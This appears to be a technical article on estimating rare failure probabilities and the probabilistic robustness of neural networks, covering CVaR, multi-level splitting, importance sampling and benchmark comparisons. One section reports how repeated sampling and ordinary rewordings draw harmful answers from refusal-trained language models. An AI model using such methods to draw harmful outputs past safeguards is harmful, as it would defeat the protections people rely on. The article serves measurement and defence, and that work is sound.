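An average failure rate over many inputs is much easier to estimate than the failure probability of a single input. Wang, Webb and Rainforth, in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, found that one random perturbation per input is often enough to estimate the average. With 10,000 images and an average error rate of 2%, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points. However, with one perturbation per image, a tester cannot distinguish a classifier that fails on 2% of the perturbations of every image from one that fails on all perturbations of 2% of the images and none of the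 rest. To show with 95% confidence that one image has a failure probability below 1%, a tester needs 299 random perturbations of that image with no failures.

Estimates of tail measures depend on only a few of the draws. With 1,000 draws, the estimate of CVaR at 0.99 is the average of the ten largest losses. If losses are continuous, the true VaR at the same level has about a 96% chance of lying between the 4th and 17th largest losses. For exponential losses with mean 1, the true CVaR is 5.6 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.44, or 8%.

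### Using the draws to choose a decision

The 3/n bound assumes that the tester fixed the decision before making the draws. Suppose engineers have 20 designs that each fail with probability one in a million, and they test each on three million fresh draws. Each design has a 5% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is 64%. If the engineers choose a design with no failures and report its test as if it were the only one, their 95% confidence is unjustified.

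Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed the scenario approach in the 2000s to allow for this kind of selection in convex problems. The designer draws N perturbations, called scenarios, and picks the cheapest decision that meets the requirement in all of them. If the only choice is the height of a wall, the designer builds it to the highest water level drawn. The wall's failure probability exceeds ε only if all N draws miss the highest water levels, which have total probability ε. The probability of this is (1 − ε)^N.

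With d decision variables, at most d of the scenarios determine the solution, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008 that the probability of ending up with a decision that fails more often than ε is at most

sum from i = 0 to d − 1 of C(N, i) × ε^i × (1 − ε)^(N − i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios from N. This is the chance that fewer than d of N draws land in an event of probability ε. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, one decision variable takes 299 scenarios and ten take about 1,570. In the case mentioned earlier with 200 variables and 99% confidence, the formula that Nemirovski and Shapiro quote gives 285,063 draws, but this one gives about 23,400.

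The designer needs only independent draws from P, not a formula for it. But the bound relies on convexity, so it does not cover training a neural network, and a developer has to test the finished network on fresh draws.

### CVaR when losses have heavy tails

An average of ten values can be a poor estimate if the largest losses are extreme. Suppose the loss exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5), for any x above 1. The CVaR at 0.99 is then 64.6. About 22% of it comes from the highest losses, which have a total probability of one in 10,000, and 90% of samples of 1,000 contain none of them. Most samples therefore underestimate the CVaR, and a few greatly overestimate it. With the exponential losses, the highest losses with the same total probability contribute less than 2% of the CVaR.

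Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, describe the heaviness of a tail by a number λ between 0 and 1 for which the average of ℓ^(1+λ) is finite. Losses with finite variance have λ = 1, and heavier tails have smaller values. When a learner picks the decision with the lowest estimated CVaR, its true CVaR exceeds the best achievable by at most a constant times

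(1/ρ) × (m × ln(n) / n)^(λ/(1+λ))

where m measures the complexity of the set of possible decisions. They prove that no method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions about the tail. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 4 times as much data at λ = 1, 8 times at λ = 0.5 and 32 times at λ = 0.25. Moving from the worst 5% to the worst 1% multiplies the bound by 5, and at λ = 0.5 it takes 125 times as much data to make up for that.

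The same exponent applies to contaminated data. At λ = 0.5, a designer must remove seven eighths of the false records to halve their effect on the bound. The ordinary estimate has no protection against them, since a single false loss of 1,000,000 among 1,000 records adds about 100,000 to the average of the ten largest. Mulumudi and colleagues propose dividing the data into blocks, capping extreme losses, averaging within each block and taking the median of the averages, so that one false record can affect only one block. This works if whoever corrupted the records did not look at the data first. The blocks have to be long. With only 50 draws per block, about 60% of blocks contain nothing from the worst 1%, so the median block would show no losses above VaR. Mulumudi and colleagues concede that the procedure is not practical in high dimensions.

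The best decision can change even when the estimates are fairly accurate. Suppose a town has 1,000 yearly records, and the ten worst losses are all 40 under design A and all 45 under design B. Design A has the lower CVaR at 0.99. If one ordinary year were replaced with a flood year that would have cost 140 under A and 45 under B, the CVaR of A would rise to 50, that of B would stay at 45, and the town would switch to B.

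Mulumudi and colleagues prove that some of this instability is unavoidable with heavy tails. In their construction, one of two decisions is strictly better under the true distribution, but in some samples adding or removing a single observation can reverse the choice. The probability of drawing such a sample is at least a constant times n^(−λ)/(ln n)², so it shrinks slowly as n grows. The proof rules out a general guarantee of stability, but because it uses a different pair of losses for each sample size, it does not show that a particular problem stays unstable as its data accumulate.

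They also trace instability to VaR, the point where the tail begins. If little probability lies near VaR, a tiny change in the distribution can move VaR a long way. That changes which outcomes count as the tail, and so which ones the optimisation targets.

If the estimated CVaR of every decision is within e of its true value, the decision with the lowest estimate has a true CVaR at most 2e above the lowest available. A town that keeps switching between two designs as its estimates change may therefore lose little in CVaR. The switching matters more if the designs differ in ways that CVaR leaves out, such as which neighbourhood floods.

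### Multi-level splitting

Some methods can estimate very small probabilities with far fewer draws than plain sampling. Suppose a classifier fails when a standard normal component of the noise, z, exceeds 5. The failure probability is 2.87 × 10^-7, so 10,000 plain draws would almost certainly contain no failure. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted multi-level splitting, which physicists had used since the 1950s, to this kind of problem. The method replaces one rare event with a sequence of more common ones. It needs a score, in this example z, for how close each perturbation comes to causing a failure.

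1. Draw 10,000 perturbations from P and rank them by score. The top tenth score above about 1.28, which becomes the first level.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
3. Move each copy through many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. An acceptance rule for the other steps keeps the population distributed like P above that level.
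4. Rank the new population and repeat. The next levels are about 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75.
5. Stop when at least a tenth of the population fails. Of the perturbations above 4.75, about 28.7% exceed 5.

The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived:

0.1^6 × 0.287 = 2.87 × 10^-7

If the copies spread out perfectly, the relative standard error is about 7.5%. Plain sampling would need about 600 million draws to match it. Splitting requires a run of the classifier for each small step. With 1,000 steps per copy, a setting that Webb and colleagues used, it takes about 60 million runs, a tenth as many as plain sampling. The gap grows quickly as failures become rarer. For a probability of 10^-12, splitting would take about 110 million runs and plain sampling about 90 trillion.

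Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts collisions between cars. Formal verification had shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting found violations of all 172 and no violations of the others, typically in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with 10^10 draws took about three minutes and missed eight of the rarest violations.

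Every failure that splitting finds is a genuine counterexample, so a positive estimate also proves that the system can fail. An estimate of zero doesn't prove that failure is impossible, because the method stops and reports zero once its running estimate falls below a limit that the user sets. Webb and colleagues point out that an adversary could still exploit counterexamples whose probability is below that limit or even zero. The score can also steer the search away from some failures. If one failure occurs only when an image contains an exact pattern, and nearby patterns don't raise the score, the copies will move towards other failures and may never reach that one.

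### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution Q, under which failures are common, and then corrects for the change by weighting each draw:

P(failure) = E_Q[w × (1 if the draw fails, 0 if not)]

where w is the density ratio of P to Q for that draw. The formula is exact as long as Q gives some probability to every failure that is possible under P. In the same example, let Q be a normal distribution centred at 5 instead of 0. Half the draws now fail, and one that lands exactly at 5 gets a weight of about 3.7 × 10^-6. With only 1,000 draws, the relative standard error is about 7.5%, the same as for splitting.

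That efficiency depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the classifier also fails when z is below −5, which doubles the true failure probability. Draws centred at 5 reach that second region with a probability of about 10^-23, so in practice they never do. The tester sees the same failures as before, reports half the true probability and calculates the same small standard error. The estimator is still unbiased in theory, because a draw from that region would have an enormous weight.

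Webb and colleagues chose splitting because importance sampling scales poorly with the number of dimensions. When a draw is a sequence of random choices, its weight is the product of one factor per choice. Fifty factors of 1.2 multiply to about 9,100, so small mismatches between P and Q can let a few draws dominate the estimate.

### Rare outputs of language models

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They usually pick each token at random, using probabilities they calculate from the text so far. A harmful output with a probability of one in a billion is therefore likely to appear if people use the model billions of times. Estimates of such probabilities depend on which part of the process is random. Some researchers draw the prompt at random and make the model always choose its most likely token, while others fix the prompt and let the output vary.

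In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a given token would be a model's top choice on random prompts. They used three small models and tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, which is too few for plain sampling. Importance sampling over prompts did best, but it has to find prompts that trigger the output, so it is at least as hard as searching for failures.

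Their alternative was to extrapolate from activations, the numbers a network calculates internally. One version splits each recorded activation into two parts and assumes the parts are independent. This lets it recombine 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones and count how many would produce the token.

Parulekar and Liu applied multi-level splitting to the activations of the same three models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). It had a lower squared error on a logarithmic scale than recombining activations did for each model. Recombination tended to overestimate, so it did better when the scoring rule penalised underestimates heavily. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The reference values were also uncertain, because 4.3 billion plain draws give only about four hits for a token with probability 10^-9,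 a relative standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu do not offer their estimates as safety certificates, because the method samples from a fitted distribution and may reach activations that no text produces.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, held each prompt fixed instead. They put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

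Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling, drawing from altered versions of the models that gave harmful answers more often. With 10 to 20 times fewer draws, this generally matched the results of plain sampling, and 500 draws were enough for probabilities near 10^-4. The comparison left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answer. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 draws give a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%, so plain sampling with that many draws cannot check the much smaller probabilities, some below 10^-6, that they also estimated with importance sampling.

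In September 2026, Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10^-9. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in a model's output, because a precise reference value is available for these. At each step of an ordinary output, the model computes the probability that the token appears there for the first time. Summing these probabilities over each output, then averaging the sums over many outputs, gives an accurate estimate of the event's probability even if the token never appears. For the rarest of these events, the reference value had a relative standard error of about 1%.

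The draws came from a copy of the model trained to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original. On GPT-2 Small, for events rarer than 10^-7, each estimate used 128 draws after training, and the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16. With an error of that size, an estimate of 10^-8 could mean a true probability anywhere from about 6 × 10^-10 to 1.6 × 10^-7. Over a billion uses, the low end would probably mean no more than one failure, and the high end about 160. For probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, the method was still over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling on average, even with training included.

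The largest model in these tests, Gemma-2, had 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers knew which tokens to make more likely. An event such as an agent deleting important data can happen in many ways, and training the copy on only some of them could leave the others undetected. Yang and colleagues warn that the draws may miss some of these ways even when the weights are well behaved.

### Errors that more draws do not remove

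A precise estimate can still be for the wrong distribution. Angell and colleagues generated 25 ordinary rewordings of almost every request and found that these could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from 1.4 × 10^-7 to 1.4 × 10^-3. A tester who tried only the original wording would expect one harmful answer in about seven million, while users who preferred the other wording would get one in about 700. Wang and colleagues, who recommend one perturbation per input, advise choosing a P that gives some probability to every perturbation of concern. No such perturbation is then left out, but the estimate still depends on how much probability P gives each one.

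Repeating a weak search does not make it strong. Mu and Lim point out that a model's accuracy under attack depends on which attack is used, and that its developer may have trained it against that same attack. A different search can therefore reverse the ranking of two models. The incomplete search for damaging noise described earlier similarly made the classifier look more robust than it was.

Dependence between draws can also make a sample much less informative than its size suggests. Suppose a tester finds no failures in three million images from 3,000 scanners, but a fault affects either every image from a scanner or none. The tester has only 3,000 independent draws, so the upper bound on the failure probability is one in a thousand instead of one in a million. Dependence that fades quickly over time does less damage. In the CVaR bounds of Mulumudi and colleagues, it reduces the effective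 size of a sample of a million to about 72,000, ignoring constants. Splitting has the same weakness, because many of the final failures may descend from a single early survivor. Webb and colleagues repeated the procedure 30 times to see how much its estimates varied.

Extrapolation requires an assumption about the unobserved part of the tail. A normal distribution and a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same standard deviation, give similar probabilities of exceeding the mean by two standard deviations, 2.3% and 2.5%. For five standard deviations, the probabilities are 2.9 × 10^-7 and 6.6 × 10^-4, which differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Webb and colleagues describe an earlier method that used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, to estimate a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that would fool a network. The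 supposed lower bound was often larger than a perturbation that did fool it.

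## Training for one measure and comparing reported scores

Sampling, searching and proof all assess an existing classifier, but a developer can also train a new one to do well by a chosen measure. The main decision is which altered images the network should learn from. Whichever images the developer chooses, each training step calculates the network's loss on a small batch of them and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. One pass through all the training images is called an epoch, and a full run often takes about 100 epochs.

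### Four training procedures

Noise training minimises the expected loss. It adds one random perturbation from P to each image and calculates the loss on the result. This takes almost no more computation than ordinary training.

Adversarial training tries to minimise the supremum of the loss by training on altered images found by a search such as PGD. The search often takes ten steps, each about as much work as an ordinary update, so training takes roughly 11 times as long. Sinha and colleagues' Wasserstein method uses a similar loop but penalises how far the data moves instead of setting a fixed limit.

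CVaR training concentrates on the worst random perturbations. In the version by Robey and colleagues, the developer does the following for each batch.

1. Draw 20 random perturbations of each image and calculate the loss on each.
2. Adjust a threshold for that image, raising it if more than a fraction ρ of the losses reach it and lowering it if fewer do.
3. Repeat the first two steps with fresh draws. More than about ten repetitions made little difference.
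4. Change the network's parameters to reduce the average amount by which losses exceed the threshold.

The threshold is the reserve t from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with a separate one for each image. With the published step size, each adjustment changes it by

(share of losses at or above the threshold) / ρ − 1

At ρ = 0.1, the threshold rises by 1.5 if five of the 20 losses reach it and does not change if two do. At ρ = 0.01, it can never settle, because the share of 20 losses that reach it cannot equal 1%. If one loss reaches the threshold, the share is 5% and the threshold rises by 4. If none does, the threshold falls by 1.

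This may be why Robey and colleagues found that larger training values of ρ tended to give better results, even on a test that tolerates only 1% of failures. They suspected that training was unstable at small values. They tuned the training value separately from the test's tolerance and tried values as high as 4, even though a fraction can't exceed 1. At values of 1 or above, the threshold falls below all the losses and the procedure averages over all 20 draws, which is noise training with more draws per image. The paper lists the values they tried but not which one produced each result, so a network described as trained for CVaR may have been trained on something close to the plain average.

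A procedure called AT-PR, published in 2025, uses the search from adversarial training to reduce the failure probability. It runs PGD from several starting points and explores the area around each failure it finds. It then trains on the failure surrounded by the largest region in which every perturbation also fails. The idea is that removing the largest region of failures should lower the failure probability more than removing the worst point, which may sit in a very small region.

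*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) timed all four procedures. The benchmark covers 229 trained models and seven image datasets. The times below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Seconds per epoch | Time for 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 5 minutes |
| Random noise | 3 | 5 minutes |
| PGD, 10 steps | 30 | 50 minutes |
| CVaR, 20 draws | 61 | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| AT-PR, 5 candidates | 160 | 4 hours 27 minutes |

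Robey and colleagues say their CVaR algorithm needs considerably less computation than adversarial training, but give no timings. In PRBench it took twice as long as adversarial training, as expected, since it used 20 draws and adversarial training used ten search steps. Using fewer draws would make it faster, but Robey and colleagues found that more draws made the network more robust. The differences in training time matter more for large networks. An epoch for ViT-L, an image model with 307 million parameters, took 82 seconds with random noise and 950 with PGD.

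### The case for CVaR training in 2022

Robey and colleagues compared these approaches on CIFAR-10, with each pixel changed by at most 8/255 of its range. They drew 100 uniform random perturbations of every test image and counted the image as robust at the 1% tolerance if the network labelled at least 99 of them correctly. DALE is a form of adversarial training that Robey and co-authors proposed earlier. All figures are percentages of all test images.

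| Training | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under at least 99% of random perturbations | Correct under a PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Random noise | 94.21 | 79.19 | 1.08 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| DALE | 84.83 | 82.90 | 50.02 |
| CVaR | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

CVaR training reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point and produced the highest score under random noise. The paper reports a lead of more than six points over every alternative, but the lead over DALE in this table is 5.65 points. The CVaR-trained network had almost no resistance to an attack.

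The advantage depends on the images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 98.54% of images passed the same noise test after CVaR training, compared with 98.34% after PGD training. Accuracy under attack was 26.03% after CVaR training and 94.45% after PGD training. Choosing CVaR over PGD for these digits would therefore gain 0.2 percentage points on the noise test and lose about 68 points of accuracy under attack.

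In *PRASS*, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with entropic VaR in place of CVaR. Their procedure also shifts the noise distribution towards more damaging perturbations during training. On CIFAR-10, 87.01% of images passed the noise test at the 1% tolerance with their method, compared with 78.32% with PGD training, but accuracy under attack was 5.09%, compared with 44.49% with PGD training. Their CIFAR-100 results contain an error, because the network's reported score falls from 64.51% at a 1% tolerance to 59.71% at a 10% tolerance, although every image that passes the stricter test must also pass the looser one.

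### Which images count

Using PRBench, Zhang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite recommendation. They conclude that adversarial training usually provides probabilistic robustness "for free", while training for probabilistic robustness does not provide adversarial robustness. They cautiously suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods for probabilistic robustness.

The second half of the conclusion is well supported. Networks trained with uniform noise or CVaR had 0% accuracy under Auto-Attack, a standard combination of several attacks, compared with 46.34% for PGD training.

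The first half depends on the denominator, because PRBench calculates probabilistic robustness only over the images that a network labels correctly before any noise. A less accurate network is therefore tested on fewer images, and the excluded ones are likely to be the hardest. Multiplying the score by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the share of all images that the network labels correctly both before noise and under at least 99% of random perturbations. The products in the last column were calculated for this comparison and do not appear in PRBench.

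| Training (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Correct on unaltered images | Robust at 1% tolerance, among those images | Both, among all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 98.24% | 84.8% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 98.14% | 85.9% |

PGD training scores three points higher than noise training in the column PRBench reports, but seven points lower when all images are counted, which also puts it below standard training. Zhang and colleagues introduce a variant, KL-PGD, that searches for the perturbation that changes the network's predictions most, regardless of the correct label. KL-PGD scores higher than PGD when all images are counted because it keeps more of the ordinary accuracy.

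Of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, the noise-trained network labels 9,417 correctly, and 480 of those fail the noise test. The PGD-trained network labels 8,383 correctly, and only 167 of those fail. PGD training therefore makes correct answers more stable, but the PGD-trained network labels 1,034 fewer images correctly, and it still trails by 721 after the failures are subtracted.

Counting only the correctly labelled images measures how much harm noise does to answers that would otherwise be right. This suits a hospital that checks a scan's label once and then needs the label to stay correct after later compression and copying. Counting all images is better for measuring how often users will get a right answer from a noisy camera, since a wrong label is equally useless to them whether or not the noise caused it. Two networks can also be compared on only the images that both label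 correctly, so that neither is scored on a harder set.

Zhang and colleagues present their choice as a correction to the code from Robey and colleagues, which included images that the network had labelled wrongly from the start. They argue that being consistently wrong is not meaningful robustness. But the definition in Robey and colleagues' paper requires the label to match the truth, so an image that is always labelled wrongly counts as a failure, and including it lowers the network's score. Zhang and colleagues also cite a principle that a wrongly classified image should have a robustness of zero, which supports keeping such images in the denominator.

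PRBench seems to use more than one denominator. It reports how much better each network does on its training images than on test images. For PGD training, this gap is 11.4 points for average accuracy under noise. Adding it to the test score of 99.63% gives an impossible training score of 111%. The figures make sense if the gap is between scores over all images, which would be about 83.5% on test images and 94.9% on training images. Accuracy under attack, in the same table, is also a percentage of all images, so subtracting it from the 99.63% does not show how much harm an attacker adds.

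### When the noise is stronger

The networks in the last table were trained on perturbations of at most 8/255, or about 0.03, per pixel. PRBench also tests them with uniform noise of up to 0.12. The table below gives their average accuracy under noise, again multiplied by ordinary accuracy so that all images count.

| Training | Noise up to 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
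| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

As the noise gets stronger, accuracy falls slowly with PGD training and quickly with uniform-noise training, so PGD is ahead from 0.10 onwards. This helps a developer who doesn't know how strong the noise will be. But the advantage is partly due to the choice of uniform noise for training, because Gaussian-noise training still matches PGD at 0.12, where only KL-PGD is clearly ahead. PRBench does not show how well a developer who expects noise of 0.12 would do by training with it.

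The type of network matters too. For ViT-L, which was pretrained on other images, uniform-noise training scores highest at every strength in the table. At 0.12, it scores 89.1%, compared with 85.6% for PGD. With noise up to 0.03 and a tolerance of 1%, the scores are 96.0% and 86.5%. Adversarial training lowers this model's ordinary accuracy by about 10 points, while even the strongest noise tested lowers the noise-trained version's accuracy by less than that.

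### When two experiments disagree

Counting all images also allows PRBench to be compared with the results from 2022. Both used ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, the same limit of 8/255 and 100 uniform draws per image. The figures are the percentages of all images that passed at the 1% tolerance. PRBench's criterion is slightly stricter because the model must also classify the image correctly before noise is added.

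| Training | Robey and colleagues | PRBench |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.2 | 85.2 |
| Random noise | 79.2 | 89.4 |
| CVaR | 88.6 | 83.2 |
| PGD | 82.3 | 82.2 |

The results for PGD agree almost exactly, but the order of noise and CVaR training is reversed. In the 2022 experiment, training on noise surprisingly made practically no difference to performance under noise. In PRBench it added four points, slightly exceeding the best 2022 score with about a twentieth of the computation of CVaR training. The CVaR network in PRBench has lower ordinary accuracy than the original, possibly because it was trained with a different value of ρ. Until someone explains the difference between the experiments, the case for CVaR training over plain noise on these images depends on one weak baseline, the noise-trained network from 2022.

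Neither experiment measures the tolerance precisely for individual images. If a network fails on 2% of the perturbations of an image, there is a 40% chance that at most one of 100 draws fails, so the image often passes a test meant to limit failures to 1%. This error favours the network for images just beyond the limit, and it can change a comparison if one network has many more such images than another.

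The accuracy figures under attack differ even more. Robey and colleagues' CVaR network had an accuracy of 0.71% under PGD, and the one in PRBench had 41.79% under ten steps of PGD. The second figure overstates the network's robustness, because its accuracy fell to 33.45% with 20 steps and to zero under the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack. The PGD-trained network's accuracy in the same three tests was 50.86%, 49.46% and 49.18%.

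PGD follows the slope of the loss, so it stalls where the loss is nearly flat, even if a damaging perturbation is nearby. C&W usually uses the difference between the scores for the right label and the best wrong one, which can still have a useful slope there. This probably explains why PGD missed so many failures of the CVaR network. The 41.79% measures how often PGD failed to find a damaging perturbation, and a developer who tested only with PGD would have overestimated the network's resistance by 42 points.

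### Giving extreme examples less weight

In September 2026, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, proposed a method that searches for damaging perturbations but gives the most extreme ones less weight. It starts from a bound on the failure probability. Although they state the bound in terms of relative entropy, it reduces to Markov's inequality:

failure probability ≤ (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss of any failure)

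The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. When the network gives a wrong answer, this probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. If the average loss under noise is 0.07, at most about 10% of perturbations can cause a wrong answer.

Lowering the average loss under noise therefore improves the guarantee. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir start from Gaussian noise but multiply its density by exp(c₂ × loss), so they draw damaging perturbations more often. They then weight each loss by exp(−c₂ × loss). This is importance sampling, and the two factors cancel. With enough draws for each image, the method would have the same effect on the network as training on Gaussian noise.

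The practical version instead draws only one perturbation per image and compares weights across the images in a batch, so a strong weighting would make the network learn almost entirely from the easiest images. The published settings use c₂ = 0.42 in the search but only 0.001 in the weight. Even an image with a loss of 10 (a probability of about 1 in 22,000 for the right label) therefore gets a weight only 1% below that of an image with zero loss. This makes the method much closer to ordinary adversarial training than to noise training.

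The search is also less random than assumed in the theory. It uses Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that alternates small steps along a slope with random noise. At the published step size of 0.3, the textbook version adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.77, while the published version adds 0.001. The method therefore behaves more like a search for the best compromise between a large loss and a short distance.

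The experiments tested the method on two networks and two image collections. The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with noise scales of 0.1 and 0.2. CLP is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on unaltered and altered images. The noise scores exceed ordinary accuracy, so they apparently count only images that the network labels correctly without noise. The last two columns again show these scores multiplied by ordinary accuracy.

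| Training | Unaltered | PGD attack | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.1, all images | Noise 0.2, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% | 78.1% | 63.2% |
| CLP | 83.23% | 44.11% | 95.37% | 78.77% | 79.4% | 65.6% |
| New method | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% | 78.8% | 66.5% |

The new method had the highest noise score in this table at both scales, but CLP leads at 0.1 when all images are counted. At 0.2 the new method leads by either count, for both networks on both collections. Its lead over PGD at 0.2 was largest for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where it scored 59.78% and PGD scored 46.90%. The trade-off is lower accuracy under attack, by 13 points in the table. Noise of 0.2 is more than six times the limit of 8/255 that the other methods trained for, and the comparison includes neither noise training nor CVaR training.

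Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir credit the weighting for part of the gain. On CIFAR-100 with noise of 0.2, removing it lowered the score of the wider of the two networks from 67.12% to 63.98%, but ResNet-18's score barely changed, from 59.78% to 59.83%. Weights that differ by about 1% seem unlikely to add three points in one case and nothing in the other. Variation between training runs might explain the difference, but the paper reports no repeated runs that would test this. In another test, adding the weighting to single-step FGSM training raised accuracy under attack from zero to 42.63% for one network and left it at practically zero in the other three cases.

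The method needs 100 search steps per image, where PGD training usually needs ten. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took about seven minutes on one graphics processor, so 100 epochs take nearly 12 hours. These timings can't be reliably compared with PRBench's because the hardware differs, but the extra steps alone mean the method needs about nine times as much computation as PGD training.

### A checklist for reading a robustness score

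PRBench reports a score of 98.01% for a ResNet-18 trained with PGD. This means that, of the CIFAR-10 test images the model labelled correctly, 98.01% kept the right label under at least 99 of 100 uniform random perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel. If any of these details are missing from a reported score, readers should look for them before relying on the score or comparing it with another.

1. What is in the perturbation set? Check its size and units, and whether the test used the same limits as the training. A limit on each pixel is not comparable with a limit on the total length of the change.

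2. Which distribution did the tester draw from? At a nominal strength of 0.1, the average accuracy of PRBench's standard network was 61.65% under uniform noise and 44.20% under Gaussian noise. Noise patterns learned to be damaging, like those of Wang and colleagues, can lower a score much further within the same limits.

3. Does the score describe an average or a level? With noise up to 0.03, the same standard network was right on 97.64% of perturbations on average, but only 89.82% of images met the 1% tolerance. For a level, the number of draws per image also matters.

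4. Which images are in the denominator? If the score is higher than the accuracy on unaltered images, it probably leaves out the images that the network got wrong. Multiplying the two gives a figure for all images.

5. How strong was the search? An accuracy under attack should hardly change when the tester adds steps or switches to a different kind of attack. If it falls a long way, the true worst case is probably lower still.

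6. Who chooses the perturbation, and what do they know? A score under random noise is enough only when nobody chooses. For blind tries the reader also needs their number, and for an attacker who can study the network, the result of a strong search or a proof.
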